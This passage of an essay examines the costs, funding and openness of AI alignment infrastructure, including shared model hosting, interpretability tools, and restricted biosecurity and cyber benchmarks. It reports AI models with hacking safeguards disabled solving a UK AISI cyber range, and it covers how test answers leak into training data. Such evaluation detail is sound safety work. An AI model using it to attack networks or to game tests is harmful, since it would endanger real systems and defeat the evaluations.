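Several people can safely share one copy of a model on NDIF because their experiments don't permanently alter it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool, let researchers run any code on a model, so each of them needed a separate copy. Users of a shared copy also don't have to wait for the model to load. In the team's tests, a standard experiment ran faster on NDIF than on the researcher's own machine for models with about 3 billion parameters or more. With smaller models,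 sending the request took longer than the time saved by sharing.

The savings from sharing depend on how researchers work. Renting eight H200s all year costs about $182,000. A group that needs them for 20 hours a week would leave them idle 88 percent of the time. Eight such groups, the most that could take turns in a 168-hour week, would pay about $23,000 each. A group that could do all its computing in one block might pay about the same by renting the machines by the hour. But researchers tend to run something for a few seconds, think about the result and try again, so they want the model loaded all day.

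Commercial prices show a similar saving. In August 2026, Spheron, which rents out processors, compared two ways of running Llama 3.3 70B. DeepInfra, which serves many customers from shared machines, charged about 14 cents per million tokens, while a customer who rented a processor from Spheron and tuned it well would have paid about 48 cents. Spheron had a commercial interest in the opposite result. However, services like DeepInfra's normally give only black-box access, which is no use for interpretability.

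### NDIF's processors and its grant

NDIF's processors are part of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. An unofficial copy, from June 2026, of NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* gives its share as one node with eight H200s and six nodes with four A40s each, which are older and smaller processors. That makes 32 processors for the whole country. NDIF couldn't get many more on Delta, since NCSA's *Delta* lists only eight H200 nodes in total, for researchers in every science.

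At Goodfire's speed, one job like the Kimi recording would occupy NDIF's H200 node for two and a half days. The node's 1,128 gigabytes of memory can hold Llama 3.1 405B, but not that model and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 at the same time. The copied page marks both models as "warm" and two smaller Llama models as "hot", which presumably means the small ones stay loaded and the big ones load on request.

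The US National Science Foundation announced a $9 million grant for NDIF in 2024. According to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, the award runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028, and the foundation had committed $6.2 million of it by August 2025. The project includes the computing service, the software and a national training programme.

The service is now open and free of charge, but NDIF's *The Fabric* restricts its publicly funded processors to researchers and students who have a US affiliation or an American collaborator. Those users need only register for a key, according to NDIF's *Get Started*. Anyone in the world can run NDIF's code, nnsight, on their own hardware. The project's developers can give the code to everyone because additional copies cost them nothing, but they can't do the same with processor time.

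If nobody renewed the grant, nnsight would still work for some time, until changes in PyTorch or in new models broke it, and users might then repair it themselves. But the hosted service could close immediately, even if many volunteers offered to help.

### Other public computers, and volunteers' computers

NDIF is one of many projects that get computing through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US government programme. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that the programme has supported more than 600 research teams since 2024, with contributions from 13 federal agencies and 28 private organisations. Most of these teams don't work on alignment. NSF's examples include a model that identifies farm pests and another that helps plan treatment for cervical cancer.

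Public programmes have to ration computing, even though some of their machines are large. NCSA's *DeltaAI Hardware and Network* lists 132 of DeltaAI's 152 nodes, or 528 graphics processors, as reserved for NSF and NAIRR users. On Delta, researchers get an allowance of service units, and ACCESS, which describes the system for applicants, defines one unit as an hour on an A100 processor. NRP, a shared research platform, asks each user to send at most two requests at a time to its Kimi model and sixteen to Qwen3. It tells anyone who needs more to run their own model.

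Users might also contribute processors, much as they contribute code. In Petals, an open-source project, each volunteer's machine runs a few layers of a large model and passes the result to the next machine. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared Petals with NDIF on the same hardware and found the two about equally fast for ordinary use of a model. Petals was much slower when a researcher wanted to change the model's internal activity, because the researcher's computer had to download the activity, alter it and send it back. NDIF made the change where the model was running. NDIF's developers ran this test, but the reason for the result is simple enough that another team would probably find the same. Contributed hardware can work, but it is better suited to getting a model's replies than to studying its internals.

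### Neuronpedia's saved pages and live models

Neuronpedia offers both finished results and live experiments, which have very different costs. The finished results take a lot of computing to produce. They include a page for each of many millions of features, with examples of text that activates the feature and a short explanation written by a language model. For the original Gemma Scope, Neuronpedia's team planned 40 million pages and asked on Manifund for a grant that it expected to spend entirely on computing. Once a page exists, showing it to another visitor costs very little. People can also download the whole collection and run their own version of the site, because Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, released its code and more than 4 terabytes of its data.

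In the live part, a visitor can steer a model by adding a feature to its internal activity while it generates text. Each request takes up processor time. Neuronpedia's *Steering* sets a limit of 240 requests an hour and offers only the models set up for live use. One request every 15 seconds is plenty for somebody who reads the replies, but it is a serious limit for an AI agent or for a researcher who wants to test many features. Steering each of the roughly 16,000 features in one of the smaller Gemma Scope sets would take almost three days.

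Larger models come with tighter usage limits. In November 2025 Neuronpedia added Llama 3.3 70B, its biggest model up to then. Users could send it prompts in batches, but only four at a time and no more than 256 tokens each, according to the site's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*.

Neuronpedia's costs were once mostly wages. In a funding request on Manifund, Lin budgeted $250,000 for the year starting February 2023, including $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers and databases. At that time the site covered GPT-2 Small, which could just about run without a graphics processor. Lin wanted to add GPT-2 XL but warned that the hardware for it "gets expensive super fast". He has since closed the request as outdated, and its figures can't be used to estimate the site's current costs. Llama 3.3 70B has more than 500 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small.

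### Package registries have bills too

Free software also has running costs, which someone could point out in defence of the comparison with open source. Programmers download Python packages from PyPI, a registry that stores them on servers somebody has to pay for. OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026) was written on behalf of PyPI, npm and many other registries. Together they expect to serve over 10 trillion downloads in 2026, at a cost of millions of dollars in infrastructure and labour. They run mainly on donated computing capacity, small paid teams and volunteers. Projects also need machines to build and test their code, a cost that the Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025) mentions along with the cost of registries.

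The objection is right, so P1 was never strictly true of ordinary open source either. The question is how much an extra user costs. If the registries' bill were as high as $50 million a year, a million downloads would cost $5. At Goodfire's speed and GMI Cloud's price, running a million tokens through a trillion-parameter model costs 41 cents, so a small experiment on 1,000 tokens costs about a twenty-fifth of a cent, or as much as 80 downloads. A donor could fund a great many experiments of that size, but Goodfire's full job costs as much as 250 million downloads.

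Hosted alignment tools resemble a package registry when people use them lightly, and could also run on donated capacity, but the comparison fails when somebody wants to train an autoencoder. Registries are also finding donations harder to rely on, because donations don't grow with demand. LWN's *Open Infrastructure is Not Free* reports their complaint that automated systems, now including AI agents, download enormous amounts of data. PyPI also gains nearly 900 new packages a day.

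OpenSSF and its partners want commercial users to pay. Other hosts already charge for heavy use, including Hugging Face, whose *Hub documentation* advises users who need higher limits to upgrade to a paid account. Hosts can charge because they can refuse access, so free riding is easier to prevent with processor time than with open-source code. NDIF could charge by the processor-hour, and nobody could avoid the fee by copying a file, but it would lose the students and academics who came because they couldn't afford processors. The registries can charge the banks and software companies among their users while keeping access free for individuals.

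### Faster code, smaller bills

Better software can cut the cost of computing. Goodfire estimates that a simpler method on the same ten nodes would have taken close to a week. A full week would have used 13,440 processor-hours instead of 476 and cost about $35,000 instead of $1,240. Lin explains that after Neuronpedia built interp-engine, the faster code let the site raise its rate limits, host larger models and allow longer replies.

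High computing costs are therefore a reason to maintain the code better. Processor time is rival, but everyone who installs a more efficient version of the code benefits from the improvement. If a fix let researchers do the same work on a $182,000 node with 10 percent less processor time, it would free about $18,000 worth of computing a year. A maintainer paid $60 an hour could spend 300 hours on that fix, and the savings would cover the cost within a year. For a library that people run on small models, the same fix might save a few dollars' worth of electricity. In this respect, the diagnosis of too little upkeep could be more accurate for alignment tools than for most free software.

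Efficiency gains will let researchers learn more for each dollar, but whoever pays for the processors shouldn't expect a smaller bill. Neuronpedia used at least part of its gain to run bigger models, and other researchers will probably do the same, because the models they most want to study keep growing.

### Which tools are like a shared instrument

The alignment tools closest to pure public goods are software that people run on their own machines and finished data that they can download. Some of these were extremely expensive to make. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce Gemma Scope 2, over 3,000 times as much as Goodfire's recordings. But that money has already been spent, and each additional researcher who downloads the result adds almost nothing to the cost.

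| Tool | What an extra user takes from the others |
|---|---|
| Code of TransformerLens, nnsight and *Inspect* | Some of the maintainers' attention |
| Test collections, Gemma Scope 2, Neuronpedia's saved pages | A little download capacity |
| Neuronpedia's live steering | Seconds of processor time |
| NDIF's hosted models | Processor time, and memory if another large model has to load |

The last two are more like an electron microscope that several departments buy together and book by the hour. P1 is false of them once they are busy, and P4 is false for anyone who can't get a booking or pay for a machine elsewhere. Money can solve this problem, though it couldn't for a closed model whose developer refuses access, but the funding has to continue and be proportional to use. A donor who pays a maintainer $90,000 improves a library for everyone who downloads it afterwards, while the same amount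 spent on computing covers 72 jobs of Goodfire's size, and any further jobs need more funding.

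## Tools that touch hazardous capabilities

P5, the premise that anyone can inspect a tool and contribute to it, is true of nearly all the software described so far, including the code behind hosted services such as NDIF. It doesn't hold for many tests of whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon or break into a company's network, because their developers keep at least some of the material private.

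### What strangers do for an open project

Anyone who finds a fault in an open-source library can read the code, work out the cause and send the maintainer a fix. If the maintainer quits, anyone can copy the project and continue it, which programmers call forking. When the owner closes part of a project, outsiders may still notice an odd result, but they can't inspect the closed part to find the cause, or copy it to continue the work if the owner loses interest.

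Fewer people also see the closed part. In an earlier example, 500 users each had one chance in a hundred of reporting a given fault within a year, which made at least one report almost certain. If the owner admits only 20 of those users, the probability drops to

1 − (1 − 0.01)²⁰ ≈ 18 percent

The owner of closed material can make up for the lack of public review by paying experts to check it. If each expert has an even chance of spotting a fault, two will find it 75 percent of the time and seven 99 percent of the time. Closed material can therefore be as reliable as open material, but its owner has to pay for checks that an open project might get for free.

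### Why developers withhold material

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, supported a collection of about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial threats. According to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the prompts, the software for using them and the related papers all had to wait for an information hazard review, which checks whether publication would help someone do harm.

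Other material could make models more harmful. A safety researcher can use a file of dangerous requests with complete answers as a test, but somebody else could train a model on it. *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of how models handle risky biomedical requests, therefore keeps its most severe responses out of public repositories. Researchers who want them must describe their purpose and how they will store the data, and agree not to use the material to improve a model's capabilities. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) presents a tool for auditing how models refuse biological requests. Because attackers could use it too, access to the most sensitive content requires a signed attestation.

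Developers also withhold harmless tests, because a model that has seen the answers in training can score well by remembering them. OpenAI gave this as one reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. This kind of leak does limited damage because the owner can write new questions and publish the old ones once nobody relies on them, whereas nobody can recall a dangerous protocol after it leaks.

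SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, has published its rules for keeping its tests from leaking. It doesn't let companies train on the tests, and it withholds the answers to the private ones. It reports only overall scores, so developers can't tell which questions to work on. It adds canary strings, unusual sequences of characters that make leaked copies easy to find. It also keeps a holdout set, a group of questions that nobody outside SecureBio sees, and regularly compares models' scores on those questions with their scores on the others.

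Suppose a model gets 80 percent of 300 shared questions right but only 60 percent of 100 held-out ones. If the sets are equally hard, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 11 points, so a gap of 20 strongly suggests that the model has seen the shared questions. A gap of 5 could easily be due to chance. The comparison also depends on the held-out answers being correct, and the fewest people have checked those.

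### A restricted virology test

SecureBio's best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well a model can help with laboratory experiments that go wrong. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio removed those that non-experts could answer by searching the web, leaving 322. SecureBio excluded a small part of virology as too hazardous, and the test covers standard methods that researchers use every day.

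SecureBio publishes models' scores on a public dashboard. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the questions are available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers who work on AI and biology. To decide whether something is too dangerous to publish, SecureBio consults people from universities, civil society and governments, or checks whether the material appears in the refusal set of *BioTIER* (2026), which sorts biological requests by risk. The VCT's access arrangement already falls between public and private, but *BioTIER* criticizes most access policies for offering only those two options, with little guidance on admitting verified researchers.

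The test's results show why outside readers would be useful. Virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions chosen to match their own expertise, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent on the whole test. SecureBio explains that each official answer is the consensus of a few virologists, and that individual experts were worse at identifying that consensus than it had expected. But it also noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the official answer. If the questions were public, any virologist could help decide who is right in those cases, but virologists now have to request access first and have a suitable reason.

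People without access to a test depend on what AI companies choose to report about it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that companies had reported variants of the VCT in different ways. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro fully or partly met at most 5 of 19 applicable reporting criteria for any one evaluation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for such reports. Better reports would help outsiders interpret a score, but wouldn't let them find errors in the test's answer key.

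### A public test with a private remainder

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argued that private tests were holding back research on reducing misuse. They released 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking to help researchers with unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a trained model. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop, or about $48 each.

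The questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but not dangerous itself. At least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of every question. The team dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, and had two more experts review each biology and chemistry question. Lawyers then checked the collection against US export rules. The developers therefore decided whether to publish, within legal limits.

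They removed 122 sensitive biology questions and kept them as a private comparison set. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, so researchers could use the public questions in place of the dangerous ones for this purpose. This is good evidence that a test can concern a hazard and still mostly satisfy P5. However, it comes from only two models, and multiple-choice questions measure knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a plan.

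Outside researchers have been able to build on the test since then. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) used a version with about 3,670 questions to evaluate a new unlearning method. The answers have been online for two years and may well be in models' training data, but this matters less in an unlearning experiment, which compares the same model's scores before and after unlearning.

The biology papers that researchers use to test unlearning methods are still restricted. SecureBio distributes them through a form that asks applicants for their institutions and collaborators and requires them to agree not to share the papers without permission. This condition also prevents forking, because if SecureBio stopped distributing the papers, researchers who already had them would still need its permission to share them.

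Some newer tests are much less open. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) published two example evaluations and restricted access to the full set of 107.

### The UK institute's cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built tests of hacking ability, for which leaks are a particular problem. It began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a server to find a hidden string of text. People play these for fun and post their solutions. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI also found the public challenges too simple. Most ran on a few Linux machines with no realistic monitoring, so they revealed little about how a model would cope with a company's network.

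AISI commissioned its own challenges before it adapted public ones, and it later began to build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can attempt a whole attack. It is harder to measure how difficult a private challenge is for humans, because AISI has to recruit people to attempt it, whereas hundreds of people may already have tried a public one.

UK AISI's public accounts of its ranges describe the networks and the results. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimated that a human would take 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

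In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, had solved a much harder cyber range in every completed run. The range's designers had strengthened its defences and had not deliberately planted a way in. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

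Zero Energy also had a misconfigured router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the edge of the network. This made the test easier than AISI had intended. AISI disclosed the error along with other limitations, such as the lack of human defenders. More reviewers might have caught the error before the models ran, although open projects also contain plenty of wrong settings. The larger difference is that outsiders can read AISI's explanation but can't check the configuration for other mistakes.

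*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) assembled ten cyber ranges from public sources such as GitHub. Anyone can inspect these ranges, but developers may have trained their models on the published solutions. A test probably can't stay both open to inspection and out of training data for long.

AISI has good reason to keep its working ranges private even if the simulated company networks contain no secrets. Someone with access to a range could train a model until it had memorised that range, or train it to attack similar networks.

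### Open framework, private tasks

Many developers of dangerous-capability tests could use the same software to run them. AISI separated this software from the tests by releasing it as an open-source package that extends *Inspect*. AISI's *Inspect Cyber* explains that test developers used to rewrite the same code for setting up machines, connecting models to them and launching runs. With the package, they describe each test in two configuration files, one for the task and one for the machines it needs. Developers can keep those files private even though the package is public.

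AISI used the package internally for several months, including for ranges that simulate company networks and critical infrastructure, before inviting outsiders to suggest features and contribute code. A student who fixes a bug while working on a harmless exercise also improves the software behind AISI's secret tests. This is common in open source. A bank, for example, can run its private website on a free web server. P5 is true of the framework, so the original argument applies to it as it would to any other open tool.

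Keeping hazardous tasks private makes the public framework somewhat harder to maintain. If the framework fails only on a private task, whoever finds the fault has to reproduce it with a harmless example before reporting it publicly. The framework's volunteers also can't run other people's private tasks, so they may break one without knowing.

Only people with access can maintain the private part, which for a range means the owner's staff, contractors such as SpecterOps and any approved partners. They need an unusual mix of skills, because a realistic range has several operating systems, firewalls and working security monitors, and the clues in one part of the network have to make sense in the others. Ghanem thinks few good ranges exist because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks, where he thinks they probably should be. The same people would have to keep the ranges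 up to date. Zero Energy's systems had security updates only from before September 2026, so its maintainers will need to update it for later results to reflect current defences.

Volunteers therefore can't do much for a private range, so that half of the remedy is unavailable. Money from users, though, may be easier to collect than in ordinary open source, as it is for hosted services. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *2025 in Review* that SecureBio has begun licensing its evaluations to several frontier laboratories, and they describe this as a more durable way to operate. If maintaining a test costs $200,000 a year, five laboratories can pay $40,000 each, and none of them can avoid paying by downloading a free copy, as they could with TransformerLens.

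A private test is therefore not a public good, so the usual explanation for neglect doesn't apply to it directly. But if SecureBio publishes the scores, anyone can use them without paying. The fees won't reflect what the test is worth to people a dangerous model could harm. The paying users are also the companies whose models SecureBio tests. SecureBio refuses any funding that depends on the results and discloses payments in its public reports, precautions that the developers of a free encryption library have never needed.

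### What older dual-use software shows

Programmers have openly maintained security tools with harmful uses for decades. Nmap, first released in 1997, finds the machines on a network and the services they run. Metasploit, begun in 2003, contains ready-made attacks on known flaws. Network administrators use both to find weaknesses before criminals do, but criminals use them too. Strangers have contributed to both tools. The security company Rapid7 bought Metasploit in 2009 and kept an open version while selling a commercial one.

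These projects show that a tool with harmful uses can still be maintained openly. They don't prove that openness did more good than harm, because nobody knows how many attacks would have failed without them. Li and colleagues point out that once someone packages a difficult attack in a framework of this kind, much less skilled people can use it.

Openness also helps defenders of computer systems in a way that doesn't carry over to biology. An administrator can test a published attack on their own machines and install a fix the same day, but developing a vaccine and distributing it to several billion people takes much longer. The comparison with Metasploit is therefore fairly good for a hacking test and poor for a virology test. It also doesn't apply to the problem of leaked test answers, because a security tool like Nmap works just as well when the network's owner knows how it works.

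Strong encryption is one example of a restricted tool. The United States classed it as a munition until 1996 and required exporters to have a licence. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, spent about three years under criminal investigation after copies spread abroad, though prosecutors never charged him. Programmers in Australia, where the US rules didn't apply, wrote SSLeay, the library OpenSSL was based on. The US government relaxed most of the restrictions in 2000.

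The restriction moved some of the work to other countries and left a lasting security flaw. American companies had shipped deliberately weak encryption to foreign customers, and much software still supported it after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force some connections to use the weak encryption, and OpenSSL was among the affected libraries.

This is a good argument against restricting something that, like encryption, is already known elsewhere and mainly protects its users. Neither is true of a virology question drawn from someone's unpublished laboratory experience, so the case for withholding it has to rest on how much harm it could do and how easily a determined person could get the answer another way.

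Restricting access to a tool may protect less than it used to, because a coding agent might be able to recreate the tool from a paper. For this reason, AISI tested in October 2026 whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. The same reasoning applies to restricted software for alignment research, but much less to questions that exist only in their authors' notes.

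### How much of the infrastructure is affected

Most alignment software contains nothing hazardous enough to hide. People could misuse an interpretability library, since it lets them change a model's behaviour, but TransformerLens and nnsight are open anyway. The main evaluation frameworks are also open, and UK AISI's open collection includes most of the tests that frontier developers commonly report.

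| Part of the infrastructure | Can strangers inspect and repair it? |
|---|---|
| Interpretability libraries, evaluation frameworks | Yes |
| General test collections | Yes, but the answers may leak into training data |
| Public hazard tests, such as WMDP | Mostly, except for the withheld questions |
| Restricted hazard tests, such as the VCT | Only approved users can inspect them |
| Holdout questions, private cyber ranges | Only the owner and people it chooses |

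P5 therefore fails for a small part of the infrastructure if we count projects or lines of code, but for a much larger part if we weigh tools by their influence on decisions. Mueller and Donoughe report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's evaluations in the documents they publish about major models or in their risk management frameworks.

The closed share could also grow without any new hazard. Any test that developers take seriously could end up in training data, including tests of honesty or obedience with no dangerous content. If test owners respond by keeping more questions private, outsiders will be able to check less of the evidence behind alignment researchers' conclusions, even if the software that runs the tests stays open.

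## A few donors instead of many companies

The second half of P2 is that some of a tool's users have money, and the remedy depends on getting them to spend it. Alignment tools have very rich users, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But most of the money for independent alignment work comes from a small number of philanthropists who don't use the tools. A maintainer who needs their support has to persuade people other than the tool's users, and can lose that support for different reasons.

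### What companies give to open source

For the *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report*, Boysel, Nagle and colleagues (2024) surveyed organisations about their support for open source. *Understanding the State of Open Source Funding in 2024* (Carter and Woodward, 2024) reports that the median respondent gave $520,600 a year, counting the value of staff time. Work by employees and contractors made up 86 percent of the total, and cash made up the other 14 percent.

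Hardly any of the cash went to maintainers. Of the $162 million that Carter and Woodward break down, contractors got 57 percent, foundations and projects 37 percent, maintainers 4 percent, and bounties (payments for fixing particular faults) 1 percent. The maintainers' share comes to about $6.5 million, enough to pay 72 people $90,000 each. Companies also employ some maintainers directly, but those salaries count as labour rather than cash. Someone who maintains a library independently, as Stephen Henson did with OpenSSL, is competing for very little money.

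Corporate support is also quite concentrated. The *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report* attributes the total of $1.7 billion to 159 of the 501 organisations that answered its survey, an average of $10.7 million each. If the median of $520,600 describes the same group, the half that gave less contributed at most about $41 million together, or 2.4 percent of the total. The report extrapolates to $7.7 billion a year for all organisations, but this figure is rough. Respondents came partly from Linux Foundation and GitHub mailing lists, which reach companies that already care about open source, and many didn't know how many hours their staff contributed.

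Staff time has an advantage over cash because an engineer whose employer runs the software knows where it fails and can review other people's fixes as well as write new ones. The employer is also likely to notice when the project is in trouble. But the employer chooses the work, so the engineer may never get to faults that only other users care about.

Many widely used open-source projects get nothing from their corporate users, and OpenSSL got close to nothing before Heartbleed, but these projects have dozens of companies that could pay. When it became public how little funding OpenSSL had, the Linux Foundation found more than a dozen companies willing to contribute. TransformerLens has far fewer companies to ask, and the richest can write their own tools, as Anthropic did with Garcon.

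### Where alignment money comes from

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what the main funders gave in 2025 and will give in 2026. (Manifund, a platform where donors choose among public proposals, is one of them.)

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
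| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no estimate | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | about 32 | about 138 |

The estimates are rough. They cover all of AI safety, including policy work and training programmes, and they count some money twice because funders give to one another. Even so, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) clearly dominates, with 72 percent of the total in 2025 and an expected share of about 54 percent in 2026.

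Economists often measure concentration by squaring each share, adding up the squares and dividing one by the result:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If there were five equal funders, N would be 5. For the thirteen funders here, N is about 1.8 for 2025 and 3 for 2026, so the field is becoming less dependent on a single funder. But the July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time. Growth has come mostly from the same donors giving more.

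Several of the funds also get money from the same people. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round for 2026, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, is paying the rest. Both men are also backing a new fund, Lightcone Commons. Coefficient Giving is trying to widen its donor base. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before. That was roughly a fifth of its giving to all causes.

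The table omits governments, but they pay for some of the infrastructure directly. The US National Science Foundation supports NDIF, and the staff of the UK AI Security Institute write *Inspect*. The institute also created the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million from public, philanthropic and company sources. The fund usually gives £50,000 to £1 million per project. In the United States, the AI Forge programme offers universities about $1.5 million for a year's research on topics such as interpretability.

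AI companies probably contribute most through their own researchers' salaries, but outsiders benefit only from the tools and results the companies publish. The companies' donations are smaller or come in kind. Nvidia, for example, has promised computing worth $250 million over five years for safety and security research in Britain.

Philanthropists support alignment tools in nearly the opposite way from how companies support open source. They give money, but they have no engineers running the software who could help maintain it or notice faults. They can pay a maintainer but need someone else to find one.

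### How TransformerLens paid its maintainers

The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects, was an early supporter of Bryce Meyer, who maintains TransformerLens. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, who ran the fund, list a $50,000 grant to him in August 2023 for building open-source interpretability tools. The fund may have given him another $90,000 in 2024, but that grant isn't on their list, which ends in April of that year.

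In the same payout report, the fund announced that it would be stricter about interpretability grants. Its managers thought other funders and employers now supported the subject well enough. That may have been true of research, but it was less clearly true of tools. The fund also shrank soon afterward. It made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, worth $5 million to $6 million, but according to Manifund it made only 20 in 2025, worth $1.2 million.

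Meyer appealed for donations on Manifund that year, at Neel Nanda's suggestion. He asked for $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for his mentee, Fabian Degen. A total of $30,000 would let him manage the project until the end of the year. His rate was equivalent to $60,000 a year, while the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds currently offers software engineers $250,000 to $350,000.

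The appeal was mainly for new work, the redesign that let TransformerLens run Hugging Face's own models. Meyer would spend anything left over on continued support. Nadia Eghbal had noticed that people crowdfunding ordinary software also readily paid for a feature with an end date. This was a sensible way to ask, and the redesign did make later upkeep easier, but answering questions and fixing small faults depended on a surplus.

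Nanda paid for the first two months, and Meyer later reported on Manifund that he had funding for full-time development through December. In February 2026 Jonah Larson took over as primary maintainer. Larson wrote in the TransformerLens release announcement that Meyer had needed to step back but gave no reason, so the change may have been unrelated to the end of the funding.

Larson had been a professional software engineer for ten years and knew Meyer from an earlier job. He had followed the redesign since the summer of 2025 and contributed code from the autumn, so he was ready to finish it. His recruitment is encouraging for other small projects, because he came from outside the few hundred research groups that depend on the library. But the handover was unplanned and relied on a personal connection. If the two had never met, TransformerLens might have had nobody to take over halfway through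 its largest overhaul.

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 with about $3.7 million left. The fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that its managers had other work they thought more valuable. They had also found some of their favourite grants, including those to individuals such as Meyer, legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund.

EA Funds has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has about $1 million to start with and usually gives grants of less than $150,000, the right size for a maintainer's salary. But the fund is for early-stage work, meaning new organisations, individuals starting something, or established groups with a new project. BlueDot Impact and the GTR AI Safety Fund, two other recent sources of small grants, also favour people and projects that are just beginning. A four-year-old library that needs upkeep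 doesn't fit these descriptions very well, unless its maintainer can present the work as something new.

### The arithmetic of losing a funder

Suppose each funder has a 20 percent chance of leaving in any given year. A tool with a single funder then has a 20 percent chance of losing all its income. If it has five equal funders who decide independently, the chance that at least three leave in the same year is

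10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8 percent

The three terms are the chances of losing exactly three, four and five funders. The last is only 0.03 percent.

The average loss is 20 percent of income whether a maintainer has one funder or five. Small losses are more common with five, because at least one funder leaves in about two years out of three. But a maintainer who loses a fifth of their pay can work four days a week, while one who loses all of it has to find another job. If each funder's application and report take a week, a maintainer with five funders spends five weeks a year on paperwork instead of one.

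The number of funders matters less if one of them gives nearly all the money. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, announced more than $30 million from a "diverse" set of supporters and named five of them. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026) records that Coefficient Giving granted $28.7 million. If the total was close to $30 million, losing the other four would have little effect on FAR.AI, but it could hardly survive losing Coefficient Giving.

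The length of a grant also matters. After Heartbleed, two OpenSSL developers got three-year fellowships, while Meyer asked for two months of funding at a time. A long grant lets the maintainer finish a redesign before worrying about renewal and gives them time to look for another funder, though it doesn't make the current funder more likely to renew.

The 20 percent figure is only an illustration, but funders do leave, even while total giving is rising. Neuronpedia is one of the better-supported tools. According to Manifund, it received a first grant of $2,500 in 2023 and then money from four more sources. One was the Long-Term Future Fund, which has closed. Another was OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, whose team OpenAI broke up in 2024. Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. A fund that the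 Frontier Model Forum set up with at least $10 million appears to be winding down.

### Funders who share a source of wealth

The figure of 5.8 percent is based on the assumption that one funder's departure doesn't affect the others, which was false in 2022. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised to give away most of his fortune. Its Future Fund opened that February and quickly became one of the largest funders of AI safety. In November FTX went bankrupt and the fund's entire team resigned.

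Other funders felt the effects within weeks. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the effects on the Long-Term Future Fund, which had received about 45 percent of its money that year from Open Philanthropy. With less money available across the field, the fund raised its standards at the end of 2022 to a level that would have excluded 28 percent of the grants it had made earlier in the year. Applications rose from 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in the first half of 2023. By July 2023 the fund was spending about $1 million a month, had slightly less than that in reserve, and had put on hold the weakest 40 percent of the applications that met the stricter standard.

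Meyer's $50,000 came the following month, near the time when the fund's standards were highest. TransformerLens was evidently a strong applicant. Because a cryptocurrency exchange had failed nine months earlier, a slightly less popular library might have got nothing, however badly it needed a maintainer.

Moskovitz's fortune also shrank in 2022, when shares in Facebook's parent company, the main source of his wealth, lost almost two-thirds of their value. Cryptocurrency and social media have little to do with each other, but investors turned against both that year. After FTX went bankrupt, Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Long-Term Future Fund, agreed to return almost $27 million it had already received.

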